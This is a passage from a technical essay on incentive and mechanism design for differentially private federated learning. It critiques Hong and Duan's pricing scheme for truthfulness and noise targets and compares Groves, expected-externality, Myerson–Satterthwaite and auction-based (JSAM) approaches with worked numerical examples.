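The left sides of the top two equations have the same sum as those of the bottom two, but the right sides sum to 4.19 and 4.62, so no refunds can satisfy all four equations. The best the server can do is refund 0.91 to a hospital whose partner reports 0.25 and 1.29 to one whose partner reports 0.75. It is then 0.11 short when the reports match and 0.11 over when they differ.

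The economists Jerry Green, Jean-Jacques Laffont and Leonid Hurwicz proved the general result in the 1970s. *Classic Mechanism Design* states that no mechanism for a simple exchange economy can be efficient, budget-balanced and dominant-strategy truthful at once. The result depends on Groves payments being the only ones that are both efficient and dominant-strategy truthful, which holds when types can vary widely. With only two types, other payments might also keep clients honest, so the four equations illustrate the theorem but do not prove it for the hospitals.

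d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet note that balance is still possible for a particular kind of quadratic payoff. With three or more people, the total then splits into terms that each leave somebody out, and the organiser can refund each term to a person it leaves out. The hospitals' costs do not split in this way, but the imbalance shrinks as the group grows. If a third hospital with the same two possible types joins, the unavoidable error falls from 0.11 to 0.035 per round. A consortium of ten could probably ignore it.

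The choice of hᵢ also affects who pays whom. In Edward Clarke's version, hᵢ is the best total that the others could reach without participant i, so each participant pays for the harm its presence does to the others, or receives money if its presence helps them. This is awkward for federated learning, where data from one hospital usually improve the model for the rest. If leaving out any one of three hospitals would leave the other two worse off by 0.2 each, the server would have to pay each hospital 0.4.

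Zhang and colleagues consider clients who might distort their gradients. They approximate Clarke's payments and avoid this deficit by calculating the payments from the loss on the clients' training records. Adding a client can't improve the model's fit to the others' existing records, so the payment is never negative. However, the calculation ignores how much the additional client improves the model's performance on new patients. It also needs the results of training once with all the clients and once without each client, or 101 runs for 100 clients, so they compute the payments incrementally.

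### Charging the average harm

The budget can balance exactly if the server accepts a weaker guarantee. In 1979 d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet proposed charging each participant for the expected effect of its report on the others, calculated from the probabilities of their types instead of the types they report. Kenneth Arrow published the same idea that year. Economists call it the expected-externality mechanism.

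Let gᵢ(θ̂ᵢ) be the expected total value to everyone else when participant i reports θ̂ᵢ and the others are honest. Participant i receives gᵢ(θ̂ᵢ) and pays 1/(n − 1) of what each of the others receives. The others fund each participant's payment in full, so the payments sum to zero for every set of reports. Of these payments, participant i's report affects only gᵢ. Adding gᵢ to the participant's own expected value gives the expected total value, so honesty is best on average.

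Assume that each of the two hospitals is equally likely to be either type. The server refunds each hospital's noise penalty at its target noise, so an obedient hospital pays nothing for noise on average. The server then charges each hospital the other's expected cost.

| Hospital's report | Other's cost if its type is 0.25 | Other's cost if its type is 0.75 | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.859 | 1.233 | 1.046 |
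| 0.75 | 1.078 | 1.238 | 1.158 |

Each hospital receives what the other pays. When their types differ, the sensitive hospital pays the insensitive one 0.112. When their types match, no money changes hands, apart from small random differences between penalties and refunds.

Honesty is now best only on average. An insensitive hospital that knows the other is also insensitive gains 0.09 by claiming to be sensitive, because the server refunds it for noise the hospital never adds. If the other is sensitive, it loses 0.20 by telling the same lie. With equal odds it expects to lose 0.05 by lying, so it tells the truth. It lies if it thinks the other is more than 69% likely to be insensitive.

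The proof also assumes that a hospital can learn nothing about the others' types from its own. That assumption would fail if a large data breach in the region made all the hospitals more sensitive at once. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet call it very restrictive and show that, when each participant has finitely many types, a balanced and truthful mechanism exists for a much wider class of beliefs.

Another way around the conflict is to rely on a weaker kind of equilibrium. Alkarmi, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design*, adapt a classic scheme from the theory of public goods to clients who choose how much data to contribute. Each client proposes a contribution for everyone and a price for everyone's data, and the rules ensure that no client can influence the prices it faces. Payments sum to zero, and every Nash equilibrium is socially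 optimal. But each client's data must benefit at least three clients, so the scheme cannot be used for the two hospitals. Relying on a Nash equilibrium also assumes that clients know one another's preferences or can find the equilibrium by trial and error. *Classic Mechanism Design* calls the concept "essentially useless" for this purpose unless participants are very well informed about each other, in which case the server would have little need to ask for their preferences.

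### A sensitive hospital can still refuse

The expected-externality mechanism balances the budget, but it does not make everybody want to join. At the optimum, Hospital 2 is 0.17 worse off than when both hospitals chose their own noise, and it also has to pay Hospital 1 another 0.11.

Before a hospital knows its type, the scheme lowers its expected cost by 0.13. Once it knows, an insensitive hospital expects to gain 0.37 and a sensitive one expects to lose 0.11, so the sensitive one stays out. The server cannot fix this by paying a bonus of 0.11 to any hospital that reports being sensitive, because an insensitive hospital expects to lose only 0.05 by lying and would claim the bonus too. The server would then have to pay every hospital, using money from outside the scheme.

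Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that this is a general problem. They consider a seller with one object and a buyer, each of whom knows only their own valuation. If the two ranges of possible valuations overlap and every value within them is possible, no mechanism can be Bayesian truthful, acceptable to both sides once they know their own valuations, and efficient, unless an outsider pays a subsidy. (Efficient means here that the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more.)

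Suppose both valuations are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A broker could charge the buyer the seller's valuation and pay the seller the buyer's valuation. Neither can affect their own price, so both are honest, and trade occurs whenever the buyer's valuation is higher. But the broker loses the difference between the valuations on every trade, which averages 1/6 over all pairs. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that this is the smallest subsidy that works, and it equals the average gain from trade.

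In federated learning, Hospital 1 would pay Hospital 2 to add less noise to the model, and Hospital 2 would accept payment for the privacy it gives up. Each has a reason to misstate what the deal is worth to it. The theorem does not apply directly, because noise is not a single object that one hospital hands to another. But Myerson and Satterthwaite cite work by Laffont and Eric Maskin that found a closely related conflict for public goods, and a shared model is more like a public good.

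The theorem also depends on a continuous range of types. In a counterexample from the same paper, the seller's valuation is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, with equal probability. A fixed price of 2 gives the efficient result with no subsidy, and both sides report honestly. Hong and Duan develop their scheme for two types, so the theorem does not rule out a balanced, truthful and voluntary version of it, but it suggests that such a version could fail if types can take any value between 0 and 1.

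### Paying once the results are in

All of these payments depend on what clients report about their types before training. *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Mezzetti, 2004) shows that an efficient mechanism exists when people's valuations depend on one another's information, provided the organiser fixes the outcome first and makes the final payments only after participants have observed their own payoffs. Earlier work had found efficient design impossible in this setting, on the unstated assumption that people cannot observe their payoffs from the outcome.

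For the two hospitals, this would work as follows.

1. The hospitals report their types, and the server announces the targets.
2. They train, add noise and receive the model.
3. Each hospital reports what the round cost it, including the errors that the model makes on its own patients.
4. Each hospital pays the amount that the other reported.

Hospital 2 now bears its own cost plus Hospital 1's actual cost, even if Hospital 1 lied about its type or ignored its target. Hospital 1's cost includes the harm done by Hospital 2's noise, so the server would not need the distance penalty.

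The weak point is step 3. Hospital 1's second report determines only what Hospital 2 pays, so Hospital 1 has no reason to lie, but no reason to be careful or honest either. If the two agree to report costs of zero, neither pays anything, and both can go back to their selfish noise. The privacy part of the cost is also hard to observe, since a hospital may learn of a leak years later or never. The server again collects the whole social cost, so it still needs a way to return the money.

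Waiting does not solve the participation problem either. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade with Interdependent Values*, Kunimoto and Zhang (2020) give an example in which the two-stage Groves mechanism is efficient and truthful but never guarantees that both sides want to trade. They then look for conditions under which other two-stage mechanisms do better.

### Honest reports and a poor outcome

Truthful reports are useful only for what the server does with them. In the buyer and seller example, a broker who wants the largest profit offers to sell to the buyer at the seller's valuation plus 1/2 and to buy from the seller at the buyer's valuation minus 1/2. Both traders are honest because neither can influence their own price. But they trade only when the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2, which captures half of the possible gains. Without a subsidy or a profit, the best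 voluntary mechanism has a threshold of 1/4 and captures 84%.

A balanced budget and a fair division do not ensure a good outcome either. Alkarmi and colleagues compare their mechanism with one that gives each client its Shapley value, the average of what its data add to every possible smaller group. Payments balance and each client's benefit matches its contribution as the Shapley value measures it, but the clients contribute too much data. Suppose two clients hold one unit of data each, and a total of s units is worth 2 − 2/(1 + s) to the pair. Adding a little more data gains the pair 0.22 per unit, but it gains the client who adds it 0.36 per unit, because the Shapley value also counts what the data would be worth if the other client had none.

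The simplest truthful scheme for the hospitals charges both of them 0.5 per unit of σ², the average harm, whatever they report, so neither gains by lying. If the four combinations of types are equally likely, the expected social cost is 2.23, compared with 2.20 under perfect information and 2.47 with no prices. The flat rate therefore achieves 92% of the possible saving. It should come closer to the perfect-information result in a larger group, because the harm a client does depends on the sum of the others' weights on error, which a server can predict more accurately for many clients than for one.

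A server that wants only to discourage excess noise may therefore gain little by asking clients for reports. It has more to gain if it also weights clients by their noise. A client with three times the noise of another should count for a ninth as much in the model, and a server that charges a flat rate without asking cannot tell which client that is.

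## Does the published pricing scheme deliver truthful reports?

As published, Hong and Duan's scheme does not remove clients' incentive to lie about their private types. It combines a distance penalty with a reward that depends on clients' reports and is meant to cancel any gain from lying. Hong and Duan check honesty by comparing groups in which all clients follow the same rule, but an equilibrium requires that a client who lies alone gains nothing. The noise targets are a deeper obstacle, because they require the most privacy-sensitive clients to add the least noise, and no payment can keep clients honest under such targets.

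### Penalty, reward and refund

Hong and Duan develop the scheme for two types, α_L and α_H, with α_L < α_H. Each client is a low type with probability η, independently of the others, and everyone knows η. In Definition 5, client i pays

Pᵢ = pᵢ − rᵢ − q.

The penalty pᵢ is the distance penalty, with coefficient β^L for clients that report α_L and β^H for those that report α_H. Under these coefficients, each type is charged for the harm its target noise does to the others, averaged over the others' possible types. The coefficients avoid the slip in the formula for known types, provided the probabilities in their sums refer to the N − 1 other clients, as they do in the paper's lemmas. A client's report also sets the weight of its update, 1/σ̂², where σ̂ is the noise implied by the reported type.

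The reward rᵢ is r^L or r^H, depending on the report, multiplied by p(n), the probability that a group of N clients contains exactly n low types. Here n is the number of clients who report the low type. With 100 clients and η = 0.5, p(n) is 0.080 when 50 clients report the low type and 0.011 when 40 do. The refund q is the same for everyone and balances the budget on average.

Proposition 5 gives formulas for the coefficients and rewards, and asserts that with them every client reports truthfully and adds the socially optimal noise. The formula for the low type's reward is

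r^L = max{[Q₂(A₃ − A₁) − Q₁(A₂ − A₄)] / (Q₂² − Q₁²), 0},

and the one for r^H is similar. Q₁ and Q₂ are averages of the probability factor. Hong and Duan define A₁ to A₄ only in an online technical report, so a server could not compute the rewards from the paper itself.

### The simulation

Hong and Duan simulated 100 clients for 30 rounds, with α_L = 0.25 and α_H = 0.75. The clients trained a squared support vector machine, a simple classifier with a convex objective, on MNIST images of handwritten digits. Each client had 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images. Hong and Duan varied η and compared the social cost under their prices with the social cost without payments. Both were highest at η = 0.5, where the group is most mixed, and the prices also reduced the social cost the most there.

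The result supports charging for noise, but it is little evidence about honesty because no client in the simulation could lie. An experiment on truthfulness would let one client choose its report and noise to minimise its own cost, including payments, and check whether it reports truthfully. Social cost excludes payments, so the curves would look the same even if the rewards were wrong. The simulation compared the scheme only with having no prices, so it is unclear how much of the saving a flat charge on distance, with no reports, would have achieved.

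### Everyone lying and one client lying

To find the equilibrium, Hong and Duan work out the clients' noise under three reporting patterns (uniform reports, universal lying and universal honesty), then assume that each client picks the pattern with the lowest expected cost. But a client cannot pick a pattern, because it controls only its own report.

In *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), Roger Myerson gives an example in which the two comparisons disagree. A seller values an object at $0 or $80 and a buyer values it at $100 or $20, with equal odds. A mediator asks both for their values and, if the buyer reports the higher one, recommends a sale at the price halfway between the two reports. If the buyer is honest, a seller with a value of $0 averages $30 by telling the truth, since he sells for $10 or $50. He averages $45 by claiming $80, since he sells for $90 half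 of the time, so honesty is not an equilibrium.

Hong and Duan compare whole groups of traders. If every eager trader posed as a reluctant one, the reported values would always be $80 and $20, and nobody would trade. Everyone prefers the group in which all traders are honest, but the seller still does better by being the only one to lie.

Hong and Duan defend the reward with the same kind of reasoning, arguing that a client cannot gain by misreporting because other clients of its type would misreport too and the reward would shrink for all of them. If all 50 low types in a group of 100 claimed to be high, the probability factor would fall from 0.080 to practically zero. If only one did, it would fall to 0.078. Clients report without seeing one another's reports, so a client that expects the others to be honest would expect only the smaller drop.

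The reward formulas have the same flaw. Before the cut-off at zero, r^L and r^H solve the equations

- Q₂r^L − Q₁r^H = A₃ − A₁
- Q₂r^H − Q₁r^L = A₄ − A₂

Q₂ is the average factor for a low type when everyone is honest, and Q₁ is the average factor for a low type when everyone reports the opposite type. The formulas omit the average a low type would face if it lied alone, in which the number of low reports equals the number of low types among the other clients.

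At η = 0.5 the formulas are undefined. Swapping everyone's type in an evenly mixed group does not change the likely number of low reports, so Q₁ equals Q₂ and the formulas divide by zero. The simulation's largest saving also occurs at η = 0.5.

### A test for one client

To test truthfulness correctly, suppose all other clients are honest and obedient. Let D_L be the amount a low type saves, before any reward, by reporting the high type and then choosing its best noise. Let D_H be the amount a high type saves by the opposite lie. Either number can be negative. Let R_L and R_H be the average rewards for the two reports, which depend on the report and not on the client's true type.

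1. A low type is honest if R_L − R_H ≥ D_L.
2. A high type is honest if R_H − R_L ≥ D_H.
3. Adding the two conditions removes the rewards and leaves D_L + D_H ≤ 0.
4. If that holds, any gap R_L − R_H between D_L and −D_H keeps both types honest.

Jean-Charles Rochet proved a more general version in 1987. *Multidimensional Screening After 37 years* (Rochet, 2024) restates his result that suitable payments exist exactly when the gains from each type taking the next type's place sum to zero or less around every cycle of types. Two types form only one cycle to check and ten form over a million, although simpler conditions are enough when the types have a natural order.

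The earlier example of a double deviation passes the test. Before any bonus, a hospital with α = 0.25 saves 0.11 by lying and one with α = 0.75 loses 0.32. The sum is −0.21, so a bonus between 0.11 and 0.32 for reporting 0.25 would leave neither hospital with a reason to lie. The bonus of 0.40 in that example was too large.

Clients' incentive to report truthfully depends only on the gap between the rewards, so the cut-off at zero in Hong and Duan's formulas can weaken it. If the formulas give average rewards of −0.3 for one report and 0.1 for the other, replacing −0.3 with zero shrinks the gap from 0.4 to 0.1, and clients may start to lie. To avoid negative rewards, the server should instead raise both rewards by 0.3 and lower the refund by the same amount. *Contracts with Private Cost per Unit-of-Effort* (Alon, Dütting and Talgam-Cohen, 2021) uses such an offset to show that a ban on negative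 payments never rules out an otherwise workable contract.

### The more sensitive client adds less noise

Whether Hong and Duan's scheme can pass the test depends on its noise targets, and these run the wrong way, as the two hospitals showed. Equation (10) of the paper gives the noise that clients choose without prices, and equation (11) gives the social optimum. After collecting the terms that are the same for every client, they reduce to

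- without prices: σᵢ proportional to (1 − αᵢ)/αᵢ
- social optimum: σᵢ proportional to 1/αᵢ

The second line is why Hospital 2's target was a third of Hospital 1's. Without prices, the distortion would be worse, and Hospital 2 would add only a ninth as much noise.

Equation (10) sets the slope of each client's cost to zero, which gives a minimum only if the cost curves upwards there. Take the constant cS as 1, and write x = 1/σ for a client's privacy loss and X for the total precision, which is the sum of all clients' x². Hong and Duan assume that the server weights each update by its true precision, so the noise left in the model is Δ = 1/√X. The curvature of client i's cost has two parts. The error bound's Δ term contributes a positive multiple of 3xᵢ² − X, and its Δ² term contributes a positive multiple of 4xᵢ² − X. If a client supplies a quarter of the total precision or less, the first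 part is negative and the second is at most zero, so the client is at a local maximum of its cost. Any group of four or more clients includes at least one such client.

For ten identical clients with all constants set to 1 and only the Δ term, each client's cost at the solution of equation (10) is 1.96. A client that sent pure noise instead would have a cost of 1.87.

In practice the weights cannot depend on the true noise. If the server fixes them in advance, according to the noise it expects from each type, the cost is strictly convex and equation (10) does give each client's best response. The odd order remains, however. The server expects little noise from the sensitive client, so it gives that client's update a large weight. Noise in that update then does more harm to the model, including for the client itself, so the client keeps its noise low, as the server expected.

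Equation (11) has the same weakness. The group's privacy cost is the sum of all the αᵢxᵢ. For a given total precision, and so a given model error, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that this sum is largest when each xᵢ is proportional to αᵢ, which is what equation (11) prescribes. The published optimum therefore maximizes the group's privacy cost for any given total precision.

An example with ten identical clients shows the size of the effect. If they share the work equally, the lowest social cost is 11.25. If one client supplies all the precision and the other nine send nothing useful, it is 6.32. Ten clients with a privacy loss of 1 each provide a total precision of 10, and a single client provides the same precision with a loss of √10, about 3.16.

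The squared link between privacy loss and precision also appears outside Hong and Duan's error bound. In *Optimal and Differentially Private Data Acquisition*, Fallah, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) study a platform that estimates an average from people who each add noise to their own number. They prove that, when every εᵢ is at most 1, no estimator can have a worst-case error much below a constant divided by ε₁² + … + ε_n², and that a weighted average achieves an error of this order.

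Their model nevertheless avoids the absurd conclusion that one person should do everything, because it also counts the variation between people. Even a person who adds no noise supplies only one data point, so extra precision from the same person soon stops helping. The same correction works for the ten clients if each clean update has a variance of 1, to represent the limits of one client's data, and the error is the variance of the combined update. The social cost is then 14.07 if one client does all the work and 9.77 if all ten share it equally. Among arrangements with equal contributors, the social cost is lowest with four or five clients, at 8.96.

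Fallah and colleagues also prove that, under a standard condition on the distribution of types, a more privacy-sensitive user never gets a higher ε than a less sensitive one. Equation (11) reverses this order. They warn that the optimisation is not convex, so gradient descent may stop at a saddle point. The solution of equation (11) is a saddle point. Fallah and colleagues avoid saddle points by using a grid search algorithm that can get arbitrarily close to the true optimum.

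### Why the targets rule out honesty

If sensitive clients have to add less noise than insensitive ones, each type would rather behave as the other. Let x_L be the privacy loss, E_L the model error and T_L the average payment when a client behaves throughout as a low type, reporting α_L and adding noise σ_L. Let x_H, E_H and T_H be the corresponding values when a client behaves as a high type.

1. A low type prefers its own role if (1 − α_L)E_L + α_Lx_L + T_L ≤ (1 − α_L)E_H + α_Lx_H + T_H.
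2. A high type prefers its own role if (1 − α_H)E_H + α_Hx_H + T_H ≤ (1 − α_H)E_L + α_Hx_L + T_L.
3. Adding the two removes the payments and leaves (α_H − α_L)[(E_L − E_H) + (x_H − x_L)] ≤ 0.
4. At Hong and Duan's targets, the high type adds less noise, so x_H is larger than x_L. A quieter client also improves the model, so E_L is larger than E_H. The left side is positive and the condition fails.

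The payments drop out in step 3, so no penalty, reward or refund based on reports and updates can make clients report truthfully under these targets. The argument uses only one deviation, in which a client misreports its type and then follows the target for the type it reported. A client that misreports and chooses its own noise does at least as well.

In a group like the simulated one, with exactly 50 clients of each type, the targets are σ = 7.48 for the low types and 2.49 for the high types (again with unit constants and only the Δ term). If the server charges each type for the harm its target noise does to the others, the savings from lying are as follows. They omit the part of the penalty due to other clients' noise, because that part cancels in the sum.

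| | Low type reports high | High type reports low | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The liar keeps its old noise | −1.346 | 0.147 | −1.199 |
| The liar obeys its new target | −0.198 | 0.333 | 0.135 |
| The liar picks its best noise | −0.164 | 0.346 | 0.182 |

Suitable rewards exist in the first row. Definition 2 of Hong and Duan covers only that row, because it holds noise fixed. A scheme could therefore satisfy this definition of truthfulness and still give every high type a reason to lie, or every low type if the server raised the reward for reporting high. A high type that lied would add noise of 10.8, more than four times its target.

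Putting the targets in the right order would remove this obstacle, but hidden actions can create others. Alon and colleagues study an agent with a private cost per unit of effort, whose effort the employer cannot see. They prove that a workable contract must require at least as much effort from a lower-cost agent, but that meeting this condition does not guarantee that a contract is workable.

In their example, the agent's cost is either 1 or 4 per unit of effort. One unit always gives a good result, ten units always give an excellent one, and three units give either with equal probability. The employer wants three units from both types, at a total cost of 3 + 12 = 15. The low-cost type could instead work ten units and the high-cost type one unit, for a total of 10 + 4 = 14. If each also reports the two types equally often, the employer sees the same mix of results after each report as if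 both had worked three units and reported truthfully. The agents would then collect the same payments at a lower cost, and no payments based on results can prevent that. A server that sees only noisy updates also has to rule out such combinations of false reports and changed effort.

### Equal weights put the order right

When the server weights all updates equally, it no longer gives more weight to the noise of clients it expected to add little. As with the two hospitals, σᵢ³ is then proportional to αᵢ/(1 − αᵢ) without prices and to αᵢ at the optimum, so more sensitive clients add more noise. The cost is also convex, so the solution is a minimum.

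The next table compares the two rules for the same 100 clients.

| Weights and noise | σ of low types | σ of high types | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| By expected precision, no prices | 296 | 32.9 | 232 |
| By expected precision, published target | 7.48 | 2.49 | 33.4 |
| Equal, no prices | 23.3 | 48.5 | 192 |
| Equal, best noise | 2.49 | 3.59 | 30.9 |

The published target still removes most of the loss from selfish noise, which fits the large gap in the simulation. But plain averaging, with the best noise for that rule, does better. This holds for any mix of types under Hong and Duan's error bound, because equal weights need no more privacy loss than the published target to reach the same model error. Hong and Duan's Proposition 1, which favours weighting by precision, is correct for fixed noise levels, but it leaves out the effect of the weights on the noise the server will ask for.

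Equal weights also make honesty easier, because the server can then use the flat rate that kept the two hospitals honest, and D_L and D_H are both zero. In a group of 100, the flat rate comes very close to the cost of 30.9 in the last row. With equal weights, the server can't rely more on its least sensitive clients. Doing so could lower the cost further, but the server would have to pay those clients and would need truthful reports to find them.

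### Who joins, and who knows the odds

Because Hong and Duan set no participation condition, sensitive clients may do better by staying out. In the 100-client example, a high type that follows the published target bears a total of 0.45 in error, privacy loss and net payments, before any reward. If it stayed out and still received the model, as a phone owner might, it would bear only 0.08. A real scheme would have to withhold the model from those who stay out or pay the sensitive clients more. Fallah and colleagues do set a participation condition, requiring each user's expected cost, after payment, to be no higher than the error of an estimate from that user's own data alone. They impose this for every type, including the most sensitive.

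The rewards also depend on everyone having the right value of η. Suppose the server believes η is 0.5 in a group of 100. If it is right, the average probability factor is 0.056 for either report, so the server has to set r^L and r^H about 18 times as high as the average rewards it wants to pay. If only 40% of clients are low types, the factor drops to 0.023 for a client that reports the low type and 0.019 for one that reports the high type, so both rewards lose more than half of their value. A client also earns about a fifth more per unit of reward by reporting the low type, because an extra low report moves the count towards the number the server expects.

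### One round at a time

Hong and Duan price each round separately, but a client's total privacy loss grows with the square root of the number of rounds. Over 30 rounds, the total is about 5.5 (√30) times the loss from one round.

However, the client pays the penalty 30 times. In a large group, where a client's effect on its own model is negligible, the client would minimise 30kσ² + √30 · α/σ, where k is the penalty rate, instead of kσ² + α/σ. Its best noise level is then 30^(−1/6), or about 0.57, times the level the one-round price is meant to produce. Repeating the one-round price therefore makes clients protect themselves too little over the whole run. To fix this, the server would have to calculate the targets and prices for the run as a whole.

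The number of training rounds needed also depends on the noise. Hong and Duan's error bound assumes a number of rounds proportional to 1/Δ, but the server announces that number before any client has reported a type or added noise. If every client halves its noise, Δ halves and training needs twice as many rounds. Each client's total privacy loss then rises by a factor of 2 × √2, or about 2.8, instead of 2.

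Clients can also learn about each other's reports during training. The reward depends on how many others reported the low type, so a client that sees its reward after the first round can narrow down that number. If it may report again in the next round, it can use this information to decide whether to lie, rather than relying on the average result of lying. Myerson shows how such information can make lying profitable under a plan that was truthful without it. In a corrected version of his trading scheme, the eager seller is honest as long as he does not know what the buyer reported. If he learned that the buyer had admitted to the high value, lying would raise his expected profit from $50 to $66.67. Letting clients report only once, before training starts, prevents this, though they could still adjust their noise to what they learn.

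A client may also want to leave before training ends. *Strategic Incentivization for Locally Differentially Private Federated Learning* models clients who take part only as long as the improvement in the model is worth more to them than the privacy they lose. Early rounds improve a model a great deal and late ones very little. Its server evicts a client that can no longer afford an up-to-date model, and choosing only some of the clients in each round helps to keep participation worthwhile. If a scheme sets a price for each round but has no rule about leaving, a privacy-sensitive hospital could stay for the early rounds and then drop out with most of the benefit.

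## Can the server buy privacy by auction or contract instead?

In Hong and Duan's mechanism, clients fund one another's payments, and each client's charge depends on an update that the server cannot fully check. A server with its own money can instead pay each client for the privacy it gives up and announce the payments before training starts. The server asks each client for its type c, then assigns it a privacy loss ε and a payment, so the client gains the payment minus cε. Because the type is a single number that affects the gain only through cε, one formula covers every truthful payment rule.

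### Pay the reported cost plus an area

Let ε(c) be the average privacy loss that the server assigns to a client that reports cost c, and let π(c) be that client's average pay. Compare a client whose cost is c with one whose cost is c′.

1. Honesty is best for the client with cost c only if π(c) − cε(c) ≥ π(c′) − cε(c′).
2. Honesty is best for the client with cost c′ only if π(c′) − c′ε(c′) ≥ π(c) − c′ε(c).
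3. Adding the two removes the payments and leaves (c − c′)(ε(c) − ε(c′)) ≤ 0, so ε must never rise as the reported cost rises.
4. Write U(c) for an honest client's gain. If c is below c′, the two inequalities place U(c) − U(c′) between (c′ − c)ε(c′) and (c′ − c)ε(c). As the two costs approach each other, the bounds meet, so the gain falls by ε(c) for each unit that c rises.
5. If the client with the highest possible cost gains nothing, U(c) is therefore the area under the ε curve between c and that highest cost.

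The server must pay the reported cost plus that area:

π(c) = cε(c) + ∫ ε(z) dz, where the integral runs from c to the highest cost.

Myerson developed the theory behind this rule for auctions in 1981, and Xu and colleagues prove the version for privacy. Step 3 is the equivalent, in the model with money, of the test that Hong and Duan's noise targets fail.

Suppose costs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the server sets ε(c) = 1 − c. The area under ε from c to 1 is (1 − c)²/2, so the server pays c(1 − c) + (1 − c)²/2 = (1 − c²)/2. A client whose true cost is 0.4 has these options.

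| Report | Assigned ε | Pay | Privacy cost | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 0.4 (true) | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

A client that understates its cost is paid more, but the extra pay is worth less to it than the privacy it gives up. A client that overstates its cost keeps more privacy but loses more money than that privacy is worth to it. In either case, reporting r instead of c lowers the client's gain by (r − c)²/2.

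### What ignorance costs the server

The client with c = 0.4 receives 0.42 for a privacy loss that costs it 0.24. If the server knew the type, it could pay 0.24. The difference comes from the area in the formula, and it makes privacy more expensive than the clients' own costs suggest. If the server raises ε for clients of type c, it must pay them c for each extra unit, and it must also raise the pay of every client with a lower cost, since the area above their reports has grown. With F(c) as the share of clients whose cost is below c and f(c) as the density of clients at c, the full price per unit is

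v(c) = c + F(c)/f(c).

Economists call v the virtual cost. For costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, F(c) = c and f(c) = 1, so v(c) = 2c. In the example, the average pay per client is 1/3, twice the average privacy cost of 1/6.

This mark-up reduces how much privacy the server wants to buy. Suppose the model improvement from one client's privacy loss of ε is worth ε − ε²/2 to the server. A planner who counts everyone's gains buys until the marginal value, 1 − ε, equals the client's cost c, which gives ε = 1 − c, the rule in the example. A server that counts only its own money buys until the marginal value equals the marked-up cost 2c, so it sets ε = 1 − 2c and buys nothing from clients with costs above 0.5. The table gives averages per client.

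| | Planner's rule | Buyer's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the better model | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| Paid to clients | 0.333 | 0.083 |
| Clients' privacy cost | 0.167 | 0.042 |
| Left for the server | 0 | 0.083 |
| Total gain, server and clients | 0.167 | 0.125 |

Under the planner's rule, the server pays out everything the model is worth to it. Under the buyer's rule, it keeps some of that value, but the rule loses a quarter of the total gain and excludes half the clients entirely. Both rules are truthful, so the server needs another criterion to choose between them.

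### Fewer clients, chosen more often

JSAM, the mechanism of Xu and colleagues, applies the buyer's reasoning to a whole training run. The server chooses each client's selection probability pₖ and its εₖ. It fixes the probabilities before training because the noise a client needs depends on how often it will take part. One payment then covers the client's privacy loss over the entire run, which avoids the problem of accumulating losses under Hong and Duan's round-by-round prices.

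The server minimises

η · [b + √(b² + Q Σ pₖ²/εₖ²)] + total payments.

Here b is the sum of the gaps |pₖ − 1/N| between the clients' selection probabilities and equal ones, and it represents the bias that enters the model when some clients' data count more than others'. The sum with Q measures the harm from noise, and Q grows with the size of the model and the length of training. The weight η is how much the server values accuracy relative to money. Xu and colleagues replace the payments with Σ vₖεₖ, where vₖ is client k's virtual cost. They assume that a client's virtual cost rises with its true cost, as it does for uniformly distributed types.

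For given selection probabilities and total spending B, the best privacy losses are

εₖ = pₖ^(2/3) B / (vₖ^(1/3) · Σ vᵢ^(2/3) pᵢ^(2/3)).

If two clients are equally likely to be selected and one has eight times the other's virtual cost, it gets half as large an ε. The best selection probabilities are zero for clients with virtual costs above a threshold and exactly 1/N for most of those below it, with one borderline client in between. The client with the lowest virtual cost gets all the probability taken from the excluded clients.

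In the CIFAR-10 experiments, with 100 clients, JSAM selected 27 clients when it spent 1.32 in total and 41 when it spent 3.45. By the theorem, the cheapest client would fill at least 74% of the places in the first case and at least 60% in the second. If the 100 costs were evenly spaced, spending 3.45 would give the cheapest client an ε of about 8.5 and a selected client with a cost of 0.2 an ε of about 0.2. Xu and colleagues point out that the client least sensitive to privacy loss can bear the highest total privacy cost. Their formula implies that this can happen only to the cheapest client, because among the others the total rises with sensitivity.

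The concentration arises because b measures how much probability moves but not where it goes. Spreading the surplus over all the selected clients would give the same b, but giving it to one client results in less noise for the same money. The objective therefore doesn't reflect whether a model is trained on many kinds of data or mostly on a single client's. This could matter a great deal in the hardest of Xu and colleagues' tests, where each client holds images from at most two of the ten classes.

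### What JSAM achieved

Xu and colleagues drew the 100 clients' types evenly from 0 to 1 and trained for 1,000 rounds on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with ten clients in each round. They compared JSAM with selecting all clients equally, using a fixed group of the 50 or 75 cheapest clients, selecting the clients on whose data the model did worst, and running a version of JSAM that is given every client's type.

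JSAM improved accuracy when the budget was small. At total payments of up to about 10, Xu and colleagues report accuracy up to 8% better than the other baselines, and their summary gives a gain of up to 15% over equal selection. Much of this gain comes from simply excluding the most expensive clients, since the fixed groups of 50 and 75 clients also beat equal selection by up to 12%. With a large budget, JSAM's advantage over equal selection disappears, as the CIFAR-10 results show.

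| Mechanism | Total paid | Accuracy, similar data | Accuracy, two classes per client |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSAM | 590.5 | 77.4% | 50.1% |
| Equal selection | 590.5 | 77.5% | 48.6% |
| JSAM with known types | 417.6 | 77.7% | 44.3% |
| Cheapest 50 clients | 341.3 | 75.4% | 48.8% |

In the last column, the version with full information did almost six points worse than the version without it. Xu and colleagues attribute such reversals to the randomness of the privacy noise, so gaps of a few points there are weak evidence that one version is better.

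The server pays 590.5 when it doesn't know the clients' types and 417.6 when it does, a ratio of 1.414, or √2, as the theory predicts. When the server selects everyone equally, its objective has the form K/B + B, where B is its spending and K is proportional to the virtual costs. Not knowing the types doubles every virtual cost, which multiplies the optimal spending by √2 (41% more) and divides every ε by √2 (29% less privacy loss).

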